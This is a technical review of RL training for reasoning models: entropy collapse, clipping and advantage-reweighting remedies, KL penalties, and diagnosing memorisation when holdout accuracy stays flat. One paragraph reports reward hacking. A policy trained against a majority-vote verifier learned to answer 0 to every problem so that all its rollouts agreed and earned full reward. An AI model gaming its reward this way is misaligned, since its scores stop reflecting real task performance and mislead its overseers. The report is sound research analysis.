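### Changing the clipping bounds

Raising the upper clipping bound from 1.2 to 1.28, a change known as Clip-Higher, gives rare tokens more room to grow, which counteracts the collapse. It also lets tokens that are already likely keep their gradient for longer. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, avoid this side effect by making the bound depend on the token's current probability. If the allowed increase is $a\pi + b$ with $a$ negative, the new probability must satisfy

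$$\pi_{\text{new}} \le \frac{1+b}{1-a\,\pi_{\text{old}}}\;\pi_{\text{old}}$$

With invented values of $a = -0.2$ and $b = 0.3$, a token's probability can rise by at most 30 percent in one batch if it starts at 0.01, but by at most 16 percent if it starts at 0.6.

Loosening the lower bound in the same way lets the probabilities of rare tokens in below-average responses fall further, which reduces entropy. Chen and colleagues combine the two changes into schedules. The most successful schedule on their main model raises entropy in the first half of training with a loose upper bound for rare tokens, then lowers it in the second half with a loose lower bound. Another lets entropy move back and forth between two limits, the lower one fixed at 20 percent of the starting entropy. All of these methods need several updates per batch, because clipping has no effect with only one.

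### Restraining a few influential tokens

Cui and colleagues target the small share of tokens whose log-probability and advantage are both far above average, since these tokens account for much of the drop in entropy. Their Clip-Cov method drops the gradients of a small random sample of tokens with positive covariance between log-probability and advantage. Their KL-Cov method keeps the gradients but adds a KL penalty on the tokens with the largest covariances.

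To test whether the choice of tokens matters, Jin and colleagues dropped the gradients of the same proportion of tokens as Clip-Cov, but chose them at random from all tokens with positive advantages. Final entropy was 0.058, compared with 0.209 for Clip-Cov and 0.018 for plain GRPO. Clip-Cov also had a higher pass@64 on mathematics than random selection, 75.8 against 73.1 percent. Targeting tokens therefore preserved more variety, but the accuracy of single answers was practically the same, at 45.0 percent for Clip-Cov and 44.9 percent for random selection.

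### Reweighting advantages

Positive advantages cause most of the entropy collapse in GRPO, so another remedy is to give them less weight. Jin and colleagues tried two schedules. The first trains only on non-positive advantages for half the run, then raises the weight of positive advantages from 0 to 1. The second raises that weight slightly each epoch. With both schedules, entropy rose at first, then declined as the weight grew.

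Much smaller interventions can work, because the updates that raise entropy nearly cancel those that lower it. Luo and colleagues' method, STARE, selects the 10 percent of tokens in above-average responses with the lowest probability under the policy, and multiplies their advantages by 1.1 when batch entropy is below a target of 0.3. Without the entropy condition, a multiplier of 1.01 was enough to slow the collapse, 1.05 made entropy grow steadily and 2.0 made it diverge. Permanent reweighting also held entropy too high and hurt training, which is why the method includes the condition.

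Xu and colleagues' method, OPEFO, calculates the correction from each batch. It estimates the entropy effect of every token, then adds up the decreases, $D$, and the increases, $I$. Updates that raise entropy get the weight $1+\lambda$ and those that lower it get $1-\lambda$, where

$$\lambda = \frac{D-I}{D+I}$$

If $D = 3$ and $I = 2$, then λ is 0.2 and both totals become 2.4. Over a training run, λ averaged only 0.001.

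### Seventeen versions of one run

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 17,000 problems with 17 different settings. No run used GRPO's usual KL penalty towards the reference model, though KL-Cov applies its own KL penalty to selected tokens. Every run made four updates per batch, except for one GRPO run that made one and another that made two. The table sorts the runs by final entropy. Mathematics scores are averages over five benchmarks, and the programming score is accuracy on LiveCodeBench.

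| Setting | Final entropy | Mathematics accuracy (%) | Mathematics pass@64 (%) | Programming accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20.4 | 68.4 | 3.6 |
| Advantages of zero or more only | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 | 10.9 |
| Lower clipping floor (0.72) | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 | 11.4 |
| Entropy term added to advantages | 0.017 | 45.5 | 71.0 | 11.8 |
| GRPO, four updates | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 12.4 |
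| GRPO, two updates | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 | 10.7 |
| Higher clipping floor (0.88) | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 | 8.6 |
| Reweighting by epoch | 0.052 | 45.1 | 72.1 | 6.9 |
| Random positive tokens dropped | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 | 8.8 |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 | 9.4 |
| GRPO, one update | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 7.9 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1 | 72.1 | 7.2 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 7.6 |
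| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 7.9 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 6.3 |
| Reweighting in two stages | 0.330 | 44.9 | 72.0 | 4.9 |
| Higher clipping ceiling (1.28) | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 5.9 |
| Advantages of zero or less only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 3.6 |

Accuracy on mathematics shows no clear trend with final entropy, so restoring entropy does not necessarily improve the model. The most accurate run ended with almost no entropy, even though its method was meant to encourage exploration.

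Pass@64 varies more clearly with final entropy. The four runs that ended with entropy below 0.02 scored between 67.7 and 71.3 percent, and the seven that ended above 0.19 scored between 72.0 and 75.8 percent. Keeping some entropy seems to preserve alternative solutions, but among the seven higher-entropy runs, more entropy brought no further gain.

Programming accuracy, by contrast, was lowest in the runs with the most entropy. The policy trained only on advantages of zero or less did no better at programming than the untrained model. Part of this shortfall may come from the evaluation, because Jin and colleagues sampled these responses at a temperature of 1.0, at which a high-entropy policy often produces unlikely tokens. A lower temperature might recover some of the lost accuracy.

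These figures cover one model and include no measure of variation between repeated runs, so gaps of a point or less mean little. The scores come from the checkpoint with the best AIME 2025 result, whereas the entropy comes from the last step.

### Which results have other groups reproduced?

Xu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also tested several of the older remedies. The next table gives the change in average mathematics accuracy, in percentage points, from each group's own GRPO run. The entropy bonus listed for Jin and colleagues is the adaptive one, with a target of 0.366.

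| Group and model | Entropy bonus | Clip-Higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +0.4 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +2.3 | +4.3 | +5.2 | +5.0 |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | +3.2 | +4.3 | +5.4 | +5.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −1.0 | +2.2 | +1.7 | – |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | −0.1 | +1.1 | −0.7 | – |

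(Xu and colleagues print averages of 48.9 and 49.2 percent for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov on Qwen3-4B, but the individual scores average 50.3 in both cases. The table uses the individual scores.)

All three groups trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they disagree about every remedy. They also used different benchmarks and baselines. Xu and colleagues' GRPO baseline scored 45.5 percent with eight updates per batch. Switching to one update per batch, with a higher learning rate, raised this to 50.1 percent even though entropy still collapsed. That gain is about as large as those from Clip-Higher, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, however, one update per batch scored 0.9 points lower than four. A gain over GRPO may therefore reflect how well the baseline was tuned as much as any effect of entropy.

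The methods introduced in 2026 report gains on more models:

| Method | Model | Baseline accuracy (%) | Accuracy with the method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARE | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 62.5 | 65.9 |
| STARE | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.1 | 54.4 |
| STARE | Qwen2.5-7B with tools | 53.9 | 59.4 |
| STARE | Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 62.0 |
| STARE | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 46.1 | 52.0 |
| STARE | Qwen2.5-32B | 56.1 | 60.7 |
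| OPEFO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.1 | 52.4 |
| OPEFO | Qwen3-4B | 50.1 | 51.9 |
| Scheduled clipping | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| Scheduled clipping | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7 | 47.4 |
| Scheduled clipping | Phi-4-14B | 52.6 | 56.4 |

Each score is an average over six mathematics benchmarks, but the benchmarks and sampling settings differ between methods, so scores are comparable only within a method. STARE's baseline is GRPO with dynamic sampling and no KL penalty, OPEFO's is GRPO with one update per batch, and the clipping schedule's is ordinary GRPO. The schedule shown is the one that raises entropy and then lowers it.

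STARE has the broadest evidence, and much of its benefit comes from longer training. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the baseline's AIME scores peaked near step 1,000, while STARE's kept improving up to step 5,000. The gain therefore requires several times as much computation. Luo and colleagues took most of the competing methods' scores from other papers, so the comparison with their own baseline is the most reliable.

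The evidence for OPEFO is weaker. Xu and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks, which inflates every method's scores. Their ablation also mislabels ordinary GRPO's scores as those of the one-update version. Reweighting only one side improves on the one-update version's correct score of 50.1 percent by less than a percentage point, and a fixed λ doesn't improve on it.

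Scheduled clipping gained less than a point on Qwen2.5-7B, where just raising the clipping ceiling did slightly better. The results for all three new methods come from the groups that proposed them. Independent tests of the older remedies produced the mixed results above.

### The policy that a KL penalty aims for

With a KL penalty of weight β, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

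To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this for the reward cancels the reference and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL is never negative, so the optimum is $\pi^*$.

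Suppose again that the reference solves a problem 10 percent of the time and rewards are 0 or 1. With β = 1, the optimal success rate is 23 percent. With β = 0.1, the correct responses have a total weight of 0.1 × 22,026 = 2,203 and the wrong ones have a total weight of 0.9, so the optimal success rate is 2,203/2,203.9, or 99.96 percent.

The optimal policy raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so it keeps the reference policy's mix of correct solutions. If the reference answers correctly 10 percent of the time, 6 percent with method A and 4 percent with method B, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 uses A 59.98 percent of the time and B 39.98 percent. In theory, then, a policy can become almost perfectly accurate without losing either method.

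### Why real runs lose the mix

Losing method B barely lowers the objective. A policy that always uses A has a KL of ln(1/0.5998) = 0.51 nats to the optimum. With β = 0.1, the equation above gives a reduction of 0.05, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. Without a KL penalty, losing B does not lower the objective at all.

Policy gradient updates favour the more common method because they change each logit in proportion to probability times advantage. Methods A and B earn the same advantage, 0.9 at the start, but A starts with a probability of 0.06 and B with 0.04. With a learning rate of 1, the logit of A therefore rises by 0.054 and that of B by only 0.036. If small updates continue, with all wrong responses treated as one option, the ratio of A's probability to B's grows from 1.5 to about 12 by the time the success rate reaches 99 percent. GRPO divides the advantage by the standard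 deviation, which changes the speed of this process but not its path.

Sampling makes the decline of method B worse. When B has a probability of 4 percent, it is missing from 72 percent of groups of eight rollouts, and a correct answer by method A in such a group raises A's probability and lowers B's. A KL penalty would eventually restore B, but the correction to B's logit also shrinks with its probability. Recovery is therefore slow once B is rare, and in practice training usually stops long before it reaches the optimum.

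### Should the objective include a KL penalty?

The main argument for dropping the KL penalty is that it holds back learning most where the reference model is weakest. If the reference solves a problem 10 percent of the time, β must be at most 0.228 for the optimal policy to solve it 90 percent of the time. If the reference solves a problem only once in 10,000 attempts, the optimal policy at that same β solves it 0.8 percent of the time, and reaching 90 percent requires a β below 0.088.

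Experience also supports leaving out the KL penalty. Shah and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the penalty's weight rose, and Lambert reports that the TMax recipe omitted the penalty because it reduced reward. Luo and colleagues trained for thousands of steps without one. Removing the penalty also saves the compute needed to run a reference model on every rollout.

The reasons to keep a KL penalty are that it can stabilise training and may preserve skills outside the training data. In Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs, a weight of only 0.005 prevented instability when they implemented the penalty suitably. Jin and colleagues trained 17 versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a penalty towards the reference model, and pass@64 on instruction following fell from 80.5 percent to between 60.9 and 72.9 percent. Average accuracy on single attempts rose, so the models' outputs had narrowed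 rather than simply become worse. Jin and colleagues did no matching run with the penalty, so we don't know whether it would have helped.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that the standard KL penalty would not have helped. In their experiments, pass@k declined with or without it, and on unfamiliar tasks the penalty did worse than no KL term. The trained models solved only about 85 percent of the problems they could solve before training.

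They blame the direction of the divergence. The standard KL averages over the policy's own responses, so a solution that the policy no longer produces drops out of the average. Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference's responses instead. Suppose the reference uses method A 60 percent of the time, uses method B 35 percent of the time and is wrong in the remaining 5 percent:

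| Policy (A, B, wrong) | Standard KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.43 | 1.03 |
| 0.9899, 0.0001, 0.01 | 0.48 | 2.64 |

Making B another hundred times rarer adds only 0.05 nats to the standard KL but 1.6 to the forward KL. Li and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that the standard KL forces the policy towards a single solution, because the optimum derived above keeps every correct solution in its original proportion to the others. But the standard penalty does little to stop training from moving the policy away from that optimum.

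DPH-RL applies the forward KL only to problems the reference model already solves reliably. Before training, the reference model answers each problem several times, and the problems it solves almost every time are set aside. The policy then trains on the remaining problems without a KL penalty. On the problems set aside, a loss keeps the probability of stored reference responses high. For forward KL, this loss has the same gradient as supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers, and no reference model has to run during training. A variant uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that cannot exceed ln 2.

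Li and colleagues report better accuracy and pass@k than GRPO on mathematics and database queries, with Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The method stores one response per problem, so any variety of solutions it preserves can come only from the range of problems.

### Resetting the reference

A run can keep its KL penalty and still move far from the starting model if engineers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. If training reaches the optimum at each stage, each stage multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. With $\beta = 1$ and a starting success rate of 10 percent, the rate rises to 23, 45, 69 and 86 percent over four stages. After $n$ stages, the policy is the same as if it had been trained once with a penalty of weight $\beta/n$, so each reset loosens the penalty gradually.

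The logged KL drops to zero at each reset, so it no longer measures total drift. Measuring that requires a copy of the original model. Resetting also does not recover lost solutions. If method B has already disappeared, the new reference lacks it too, and the penalty will then make it harder to relearn.

### Trust regions and low-rank adapters

A trust region limits how far the policy may move from the one that generated the batch. Qi and colleagues' DPPO sets this limit on an estimated divergence instead of the importance ratio. Its simplest version groups all tokens except the sampled one and measures how much probability has moved between the sampled token and that group. If the limit were 0.1, for example, a rare token's probability could rise a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, which ratio clipping would prevent. Qi and colleagues report steadier training and better AIME 2024 results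 than GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The theory behind trust-region methods explains why small divergences matter but gives no practical guarantee for long responses. One bound subtracts $2T(T-1)D^2$ from the predicted improvement when rewards are at most 1, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $D$ is the largest divergence at any position. For 1,000 tokens and $D = 0.001$, this is about 2, more than the whole range of the reward. Like clipping, a trust region restarts with each batch, so it does not limit the total KL to the reference.

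Low-rank adapters restrict the form of the update. The original weight matrix $W$ stays fixed, and training changes only two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Switching the adapter off restores the starting model, so computing the KL doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory.

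An adapter restricts the directions in which the weights can change, but not how far they can move. Even a rank-1 change to the output layer can make one token overwhelmingly likely in many contexts if it is large enough, so an adapter guarantees neither high entropy nor low KL. The comparisons by Jin et al., Xu et al. and Chen et al. do not include adapters, so they don't show how much an adapter would slow entropy collapse in practice.

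## When does full training reward with flat holdout accuracy mean memorisation?

Training reward can approach its maximum while holdout accuracy stays flat, even when the policy's entropy and KL stay in a normal range. Memorised answers produce this pattern, but so do a holdout that is too hard or too small, responses that hit the length limit, and a model that was already close to its best accuracy. Inferring memorisation requires ruling out these alternatives and finding evidence that ties the reward to the particular training problems.

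### Saturation with eight training problems

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on sets of 8 to 2,048 problems, for 496 updates per run. They kept only problems that the untrained model solved at least once, but not every time, in 16 attempts. As noted earlier, they mark saturation at the first step, $t_{\text{sat}}$, where training reward reaches 99 percent of its maximum in the run. If $M(t)$ is accuracy on a held-out benchmark at step $t$, their other main measures are

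$$\text{gain before saturation} = M(t_{\text{sat}}) - M(0)$$

$$\text{residual gain} = \max_{t \ge t_{\text{sat}}} M(t) - M(t_{\text{sat}})$$

The saturation step is defined relative to the run's own maximum reward. A run that peaks at 0.60 saturates at 0.594, so a run can saturate without reaching full reward. The step is also only a rough marker, because each batch has 512 rollouts and sampling noise can move a mean reward near 0.9 by about 1.3 percentage points, which is more than the 1 percent margin in the definition.

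The table shows the runs on eight mathematics problems. MATH-500 and AMC are mathematics benchmarks, and SCP-Hard is a set of 50 hard science problems. Gains are in percentage points.

| Model | Saturation step | MATH-500, gain before | MATH-500, residual | AMC, gain before | SCP-Hard, gain before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 | 18.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
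| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 | 8.8 | 3.9 |

The residual cannot be negative under the stated definition, because the maximum includes the saturation step. Rahman and colleagues must have calculated Llama's −1.9 in some other way, and the negative value probably means that accuracy fell after step 55. A fuller table in the same paper gives Qwen2.5-1.5B a MATH-500 gain of 42.6 points instead of 32.1, and Llama an SCP-Hard gain of 2.0 instead of 3.9.

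With eight problems and 64 prompts per batch, each problem appears eight times per step and gets 64 rollouts. By step 55, Llama had attempted each problem about 3,500 times. That is enough to memorise eight answers, but memorisation does not explain the 10.8 points Llama gained on new problems. At the same step, a Llama run on 2,048 problems scored 0.9 points lower on average over the mathematics benchmarks, despite seeing each problem fewer than two times. The early gain therefore hardly depended on repetition. The two runs diverged later. Llama needed at least 512 problems to generalise well, so the run on eight problems stopped improving below the level the model could reach with more.

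Rahman and colleagues conclude that a long climb before saturation predicts generalisation. Models that saturated later did gain more on AMC and SCP-Hard, but on MATH-500 Qwen2.5-1.5B gained more than the mathematics model that saturated 132 steps later. Results on their grid and graph puzzles are also mixed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saturated at step 29 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B at step 150. On one puzzle, Quantum Lock, Llama gained 10.1 points before saturation and 7.1 after it, compared with 8.3 and 4.9 for Qwen. On the other, Largest Island, Llama gained 1.8 points before saturation and Qwen gained 19.8. Fast saturation is a reason to check for memorisation, but some models keep learning after it.

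### Training on wrong answers

A policy that solves problems earns a different reward from one that memorises answers when some of the training labels are wrong. If 70 percent of the labels are wrong, a policy that always answers correctly earns a reward of only 0.3, so any reward well above that must come from producing the wrong labels.

To build such a test, Rahman and colleagues sampled 96 responses to each selected problem and replaced the correct label with the model's most frequent wrong answer. They corrupted various shares of a set of 2,048 problems, which the policy went through about 15 times in 496 steps. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains on held-out problems when up to 70 percent of the training labels were wrong, while Llama got worse at 50 percent and above. Qwen's training reward fell as the share of wrong labels rose. Llama's reward curves on mathematics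 were nearly identical at every level of corruption, so it fitted wrong labels almost as fast as right ones.

This is better evidence of memorisation than fast saturation, because solving the problems correctly would have lowered the reward. But the wrong labels were answers the model already gave often. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 20 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 30 percent of the time, the wrong label starts with more reward and is easier to learn. A policy could also match many such labels by adopting a systematic mistake, such as never halving an area, without storing any individual answer. Llama's wrong answers may have been more concentrated than Qwen's. Labels that no common mistake produces would better test whether the policy stores individual answers, but it might never generate those labels and so never earn the reward.

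Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared both sorts of wrong label in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, and learning a wrong answer did more harm than getting no useful reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem about wind pressure whose correct answer is about 12.7. With that label, the model reached 73.4 percent on MATH-500. With the label 4, which the untrained model sometimes gave, training accuracy still converged but the MATH-500 score was only 57.0 percent. With a huge number that the model never guessed, training accuracy did not converge and the score was 64.4 percent.

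The difference explains why this form of training looks very tolerant of errors in some experiments. Wang and colleagues also gave random wrong labels to 60 percent of 1,209 problems, mostly by adding or subtracting small numbers, and MATH-500 accuracy dropped only from 73.6 to 71.8 percent. A policy's answer seldom matches a random wrong label, so most of those labels give every rollout a reward of zero and provide no training signal, and the policy learns mainly from the correct labels.

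*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a theory of verifiers that err at random. Let $J$ be the rate at which the verifier accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If $J$ is positive, errors mainly slow learning, and if it is negative, wrong responses come to dominate. In Rahman and colleagues' test, the verifier always rejects the right answer to a corrupted problem and accepts one wrong answer, so $J$ is negative for that problem even if the rest of the set is clean. The theory predicts that the policy will learn the wrong answer wherever it can. How much that damages accuracy on other problems depends on what the policy learns to produce that answer.

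### Varied answers and unsupported reasoning

Rahman and colleagues found that Llama saturated early even though it had a higher diversity score than the Qwen models during training on eight mathematics problems. Low diversity would seem a natural explanation for early saturation, since a policy that explores little might settle on a few memorised responses, but it doesn't fit this result.

They calculated the score by sampling 16 responses per problem and having GPT-4o group them by method. If the responses fall into $K$ groups and the entropy of the group shares is $H$, the score is

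$$\frac{e^{H}-1}{K-1}$$

and zero if there is only one group. This formula measures how evenly the responses are spread over the methods found, rather than how many methods there are. Two methods with eight responses each score 1, and so do 16 methods with one response each. Llama's higher score therefore doesn't establish that it used more methods. On MATH-500 problems its diversity was much lower than on the training problems.

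The models differed more clearly in their reasoning. Rahman and colleagues call a response faithful if its reasoning contains the information needed to justify the final answer and is consistent with it, even if the answer is wrong. OpenAI's o3 judged the faithfulness of 16 responses to each of eight training problems at several points in the run. On mathematics, a much smaller share of Llama's correct responses was faithful. This is consistent with memorisation, because a model that has stored an answer can give it even when its reasoning leads elsewhere.

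On science problems, however, the reasoning supported the answer in most correct responses from every model, and on the graph puzzles Llama and Qwen were about equal. Rahman and colleagues then measured diversity among faithful responses only, and in each domain the model that generalised best had the highest diversity. They arrived at this combined measure after none of the simpler ones had separated the models in every domain, so it needs testing on new models before anyone uses it to predict generalisation.

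The use of o3 as the judge is another weakness. Rahman and colleagues compared o3 with two other language models and found Cohen's kappa values of 0.75 and 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison used only 16 responses, all from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The main claim is about Llama's reasoning, and nobody checked whether the judges agree on that. Rahman and colleagues describe the agreement with the judges in a small manual check as fair.

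### Does pretraining decide the outcome?

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the model families to pretraining. The Qwen mathematics models had seen an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, and the policy may need that training to find reasoning that works before it memorises the answers.

To test this, they continued pretraining the Llama-3.2-3B base model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematics. They then fine-tuned both this model and the original on 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. When they ran reinforcement learning on eight problems, fine-tuning on reasoning traces delayed saturation, made the reasoning more faithful and allowed real gains on held-out problems. The extra pretraining enlarged those gains. Fine-tuning on solutions alone gave no substantial gain in this setting, even after the extra pretraining.

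Llama can therefore saturate early or late depending on its earlier training, so its architecture alone does not explain the contrast. But the experiment changes saturation, faithfulness and generalisation together, so it cannot show that slow saturation causes generalisation. Lowering the learning rate would also delay saturation, and there is no reason to expect the same benefit from it.

### More updates per batch

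Jin and colleagues also produced a gap between training and test results by going from one to four updates per batch. This deepened the entropy collapse and raised training reward by about 0.1, but it raised average test accuracy in mathematics by less than one point. They suggest that the extra updates made the model overfit its training problems.

The average gain is small because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. The table's first average weights benchmarks equally, as Jin and colleagues do, and the second weights problems equally.

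| Benchmark | Problems | One update (%) | Four updates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 28.8 | 31.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 14.7 | 14.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 64.4 | 75.4 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 34.6 | 31.1 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 78.1 | 72.1 |
| Average over benchmarks | | 44.1 | 45.0 |
| Average over problems | 872 | 60.1 | 56.1 |

In the first average, an 11-point gain on the 40 AMC problems outweighs losses on 772 others. With every problem weighted equally, accuracy fell by four points while training reward rose, which is a stronger sign of overfitting than the flat average. But accuracy on programming problems rose from 7.9 to 12.4 percent, which memorised answers cannot explain because the training set contained only mathematics. Making four updates per batch also quadruples the total number of updates, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of reusing old rollouts from that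 of longer training. Reward may not have been close to its maximum in either run, and the fall in entropy could reflect either memorised answers or more consistent solutions.

### One training problem and continued improvement

In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the model kept improving on benchmarks after its training reward saturated. Training on the wind-pressure problem alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6 to about 35 percent, almost as high as training on 1,209 problems did. Accuracy on the training problem saturated before step 100, but the benchmark average rose by another 3.4 points from step 100 to step 1,540. With a different training problem, it rose by 9.9 points from step 500 to step 2,000, also after saturation.

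The policy memorised its training problem. The label in the data set was 12.8, but the untrained model gave 12.7 in 58 percent of samples and 12.8 in only 6 percent, so the policy had to give up the more accurate answer to earn full reward. After about 1,400 steps and 1.4 million rollouts, its responses to the training problem were a multilingual jumble with the correct calculation mixed in, while its responses to test problems remained readable and accurate. A policy can therefore memorise one problem while improving on others, so rising holdout accuracy does not rule out memorisation of the training problems.

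Learning can continue because saturated reward is rarely perfect. If 99 percent of rollouts succeed, 7.7 percent of groups of eight contain at least one failure. Wang and colleagues used 128 groups per step, so about ten would still provide a learning signal. Chen and colleagues, in their study of overtraining, point out that training measures only success counts, such as 7/8 or 8/8, and not the policy's true success rate. A policy with a true success rate of 90 percent gets all eight right 43 percent of the time.

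Without the entropy bonus, Wang and colleagues saw little improvement after step 150. Adding it raised average accuracy by 2.3 points, and sampling at a higher temperature added another 0.8. Rahman and colleagues used no entropy bonus and stopped after 496 updates, whereas Wang and colleagues trained for up to 2,000 steps. These differences may explain why Rahman and colleagues found residual gains of only 1.5 points on MATH-500 for the same model.

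It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from better reasoning. Wang and colleagues also trained the model with a format reward, given for any answer the verifier could read, right or wrong. That alone raised MATH-500 accuracy from 36.0 to 65.0 percent. Before training, about 40 percent of this model's responses on the benchmark ended in repetition, which can keep a response from reaching an answer. Rewarding the correct answer to the single problem raised accuracy 7.4 points more than the format reward did. Formatting does not explain all of the improvement, because accuracy on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench kept rising after the share of responses with a boxed answer had levelled off.

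The same format correction may explain much of the 29.7-point gain that Rahman and colleagues measured for this model before saturation. The prompts and sampling settings differ, so the similarity to Wang and colleagues' 29 points may be a coincidence. But a large benchmark gain before saturation is weak evidence of new mathematical ability unless the starting score fairly measured the ability the model already had.

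### Other reasons for a flat holdout curve

Holdout accuracy may stay flat because the model is already near the highest accuracy that this kind of training can give it. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, started at 35.6 percent on Wang and colleagues' six benchmarks. Training on one problem raised it to 37.1 percent, and training on 1,209 problems raised it to 38.2 percent. The small gain from one problem is weak evidence of memorisation, because 1,209 problems added only about one more point. Training the same starting model on a larger and more varied set is therefore a useful control. If holdout accuracy rises in that run, as it did for Llama in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the model had room to improve.

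Holdout accuracy may also stay flat because the holdout tests a different skill or is too hard. A policy trained on short algebra problems could become much better at algebra without solving any more olympiad geometry problems. If the success rate on 30 very hard problems rises fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, 16 samples per problem would yield about two correct responses instead of none, and the curve would look flat. A second holdout from the same source and difficulty range as the training problems helps separate these cases from memorisation. If accuracy rises on that set but not on the benchmark, this points to poor transfer or excessive difficulty rather than stored answers.

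A length limit can keep holdout accuracy flat as responses grow longer, because a response that reaches the limit usually has no final answer and scores zero. Suppose accuracy among finished responses rises from 60 to 70 percent, while the share of unfinished ones grows from 10 to 23 percent. Overall accuracy stays at about 54 percent. Training reward may still rise if responses to the training problems are short enough to fit within the limit. Rahman and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens in their main experiments and Jin and colleagues allowed 4,096, and a long solution can exceed either. Logging the share of unfinished responses, or evaluating a few checkpoints with a higher limit, will show whether this is happening.

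A policy can also reach full training reward by exploiting the verifier, without memorising any answers. Rahman and colleagues replaced the answer key with a majority vote, which rewards a response for agreeing with most of the other responses to the same problem. Late in one run, Qwen2.5-3B calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 to an unrelated question about a spinning wheel. All the rollouts agreed, so all of them earned full reward. The policy had exploited a flaw in the reward by learning one answer that worked for every problem, rather than memorising the training set.

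Holdout accuracy can also be good while training reward is low, or flatten before training reward is full. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports satisfactory test performance while training reward stayed relatively low, in runs that periodically substituted a rank-1 component of the weights. In Wang and colleagues' run on 1,209 problems, test accuracy stopped improving after about 1,000 steps, although training accuracy had still not saturated after 2,000.

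### How much noise is in holdout accuracy?

If a policy answers each of $n$ problems once and its accuracy is $a$, the 95 percent interval extends about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

on either side of the measured value. At 60 percent accuracy, that is 4.3 points for 500 problems and 17.5 points for 30. A curve on a benchmark as small as AIME can therefore look flat while the policy improves by ten points, or appear to rise when nothing has changed.

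Taking several samples per problem reduces only part of the noise. Suppose that a policy solves half of the problems 90 percent of the time and the other half 30 percent of the time. With 16 samples on each of 30 problems, the interval shrinks only from 17.5 to about 11 points, because the result still depends on which 30 problems were chosen. For detecting change on those 30 problems alone, the interval is about 3.5 points for one checkpoint and 5 points for the difference between two. Averaging over samples therefore gives a fairly steady accuracy curve for those problems, but the curve may still be a poor guide to other problems of the same kind.

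Comparing checkpoints problem by problem also reduces noise. If 40 of 500 problems change from wrong to right and 30 change from right to wrong, accuracy rises by 2 points, with an interval of about 3.3 points on either side. If the two scores were treated as independent, the interval would be about 6 points on either side. The 2-point rise is indistinguishable from zero with either method.

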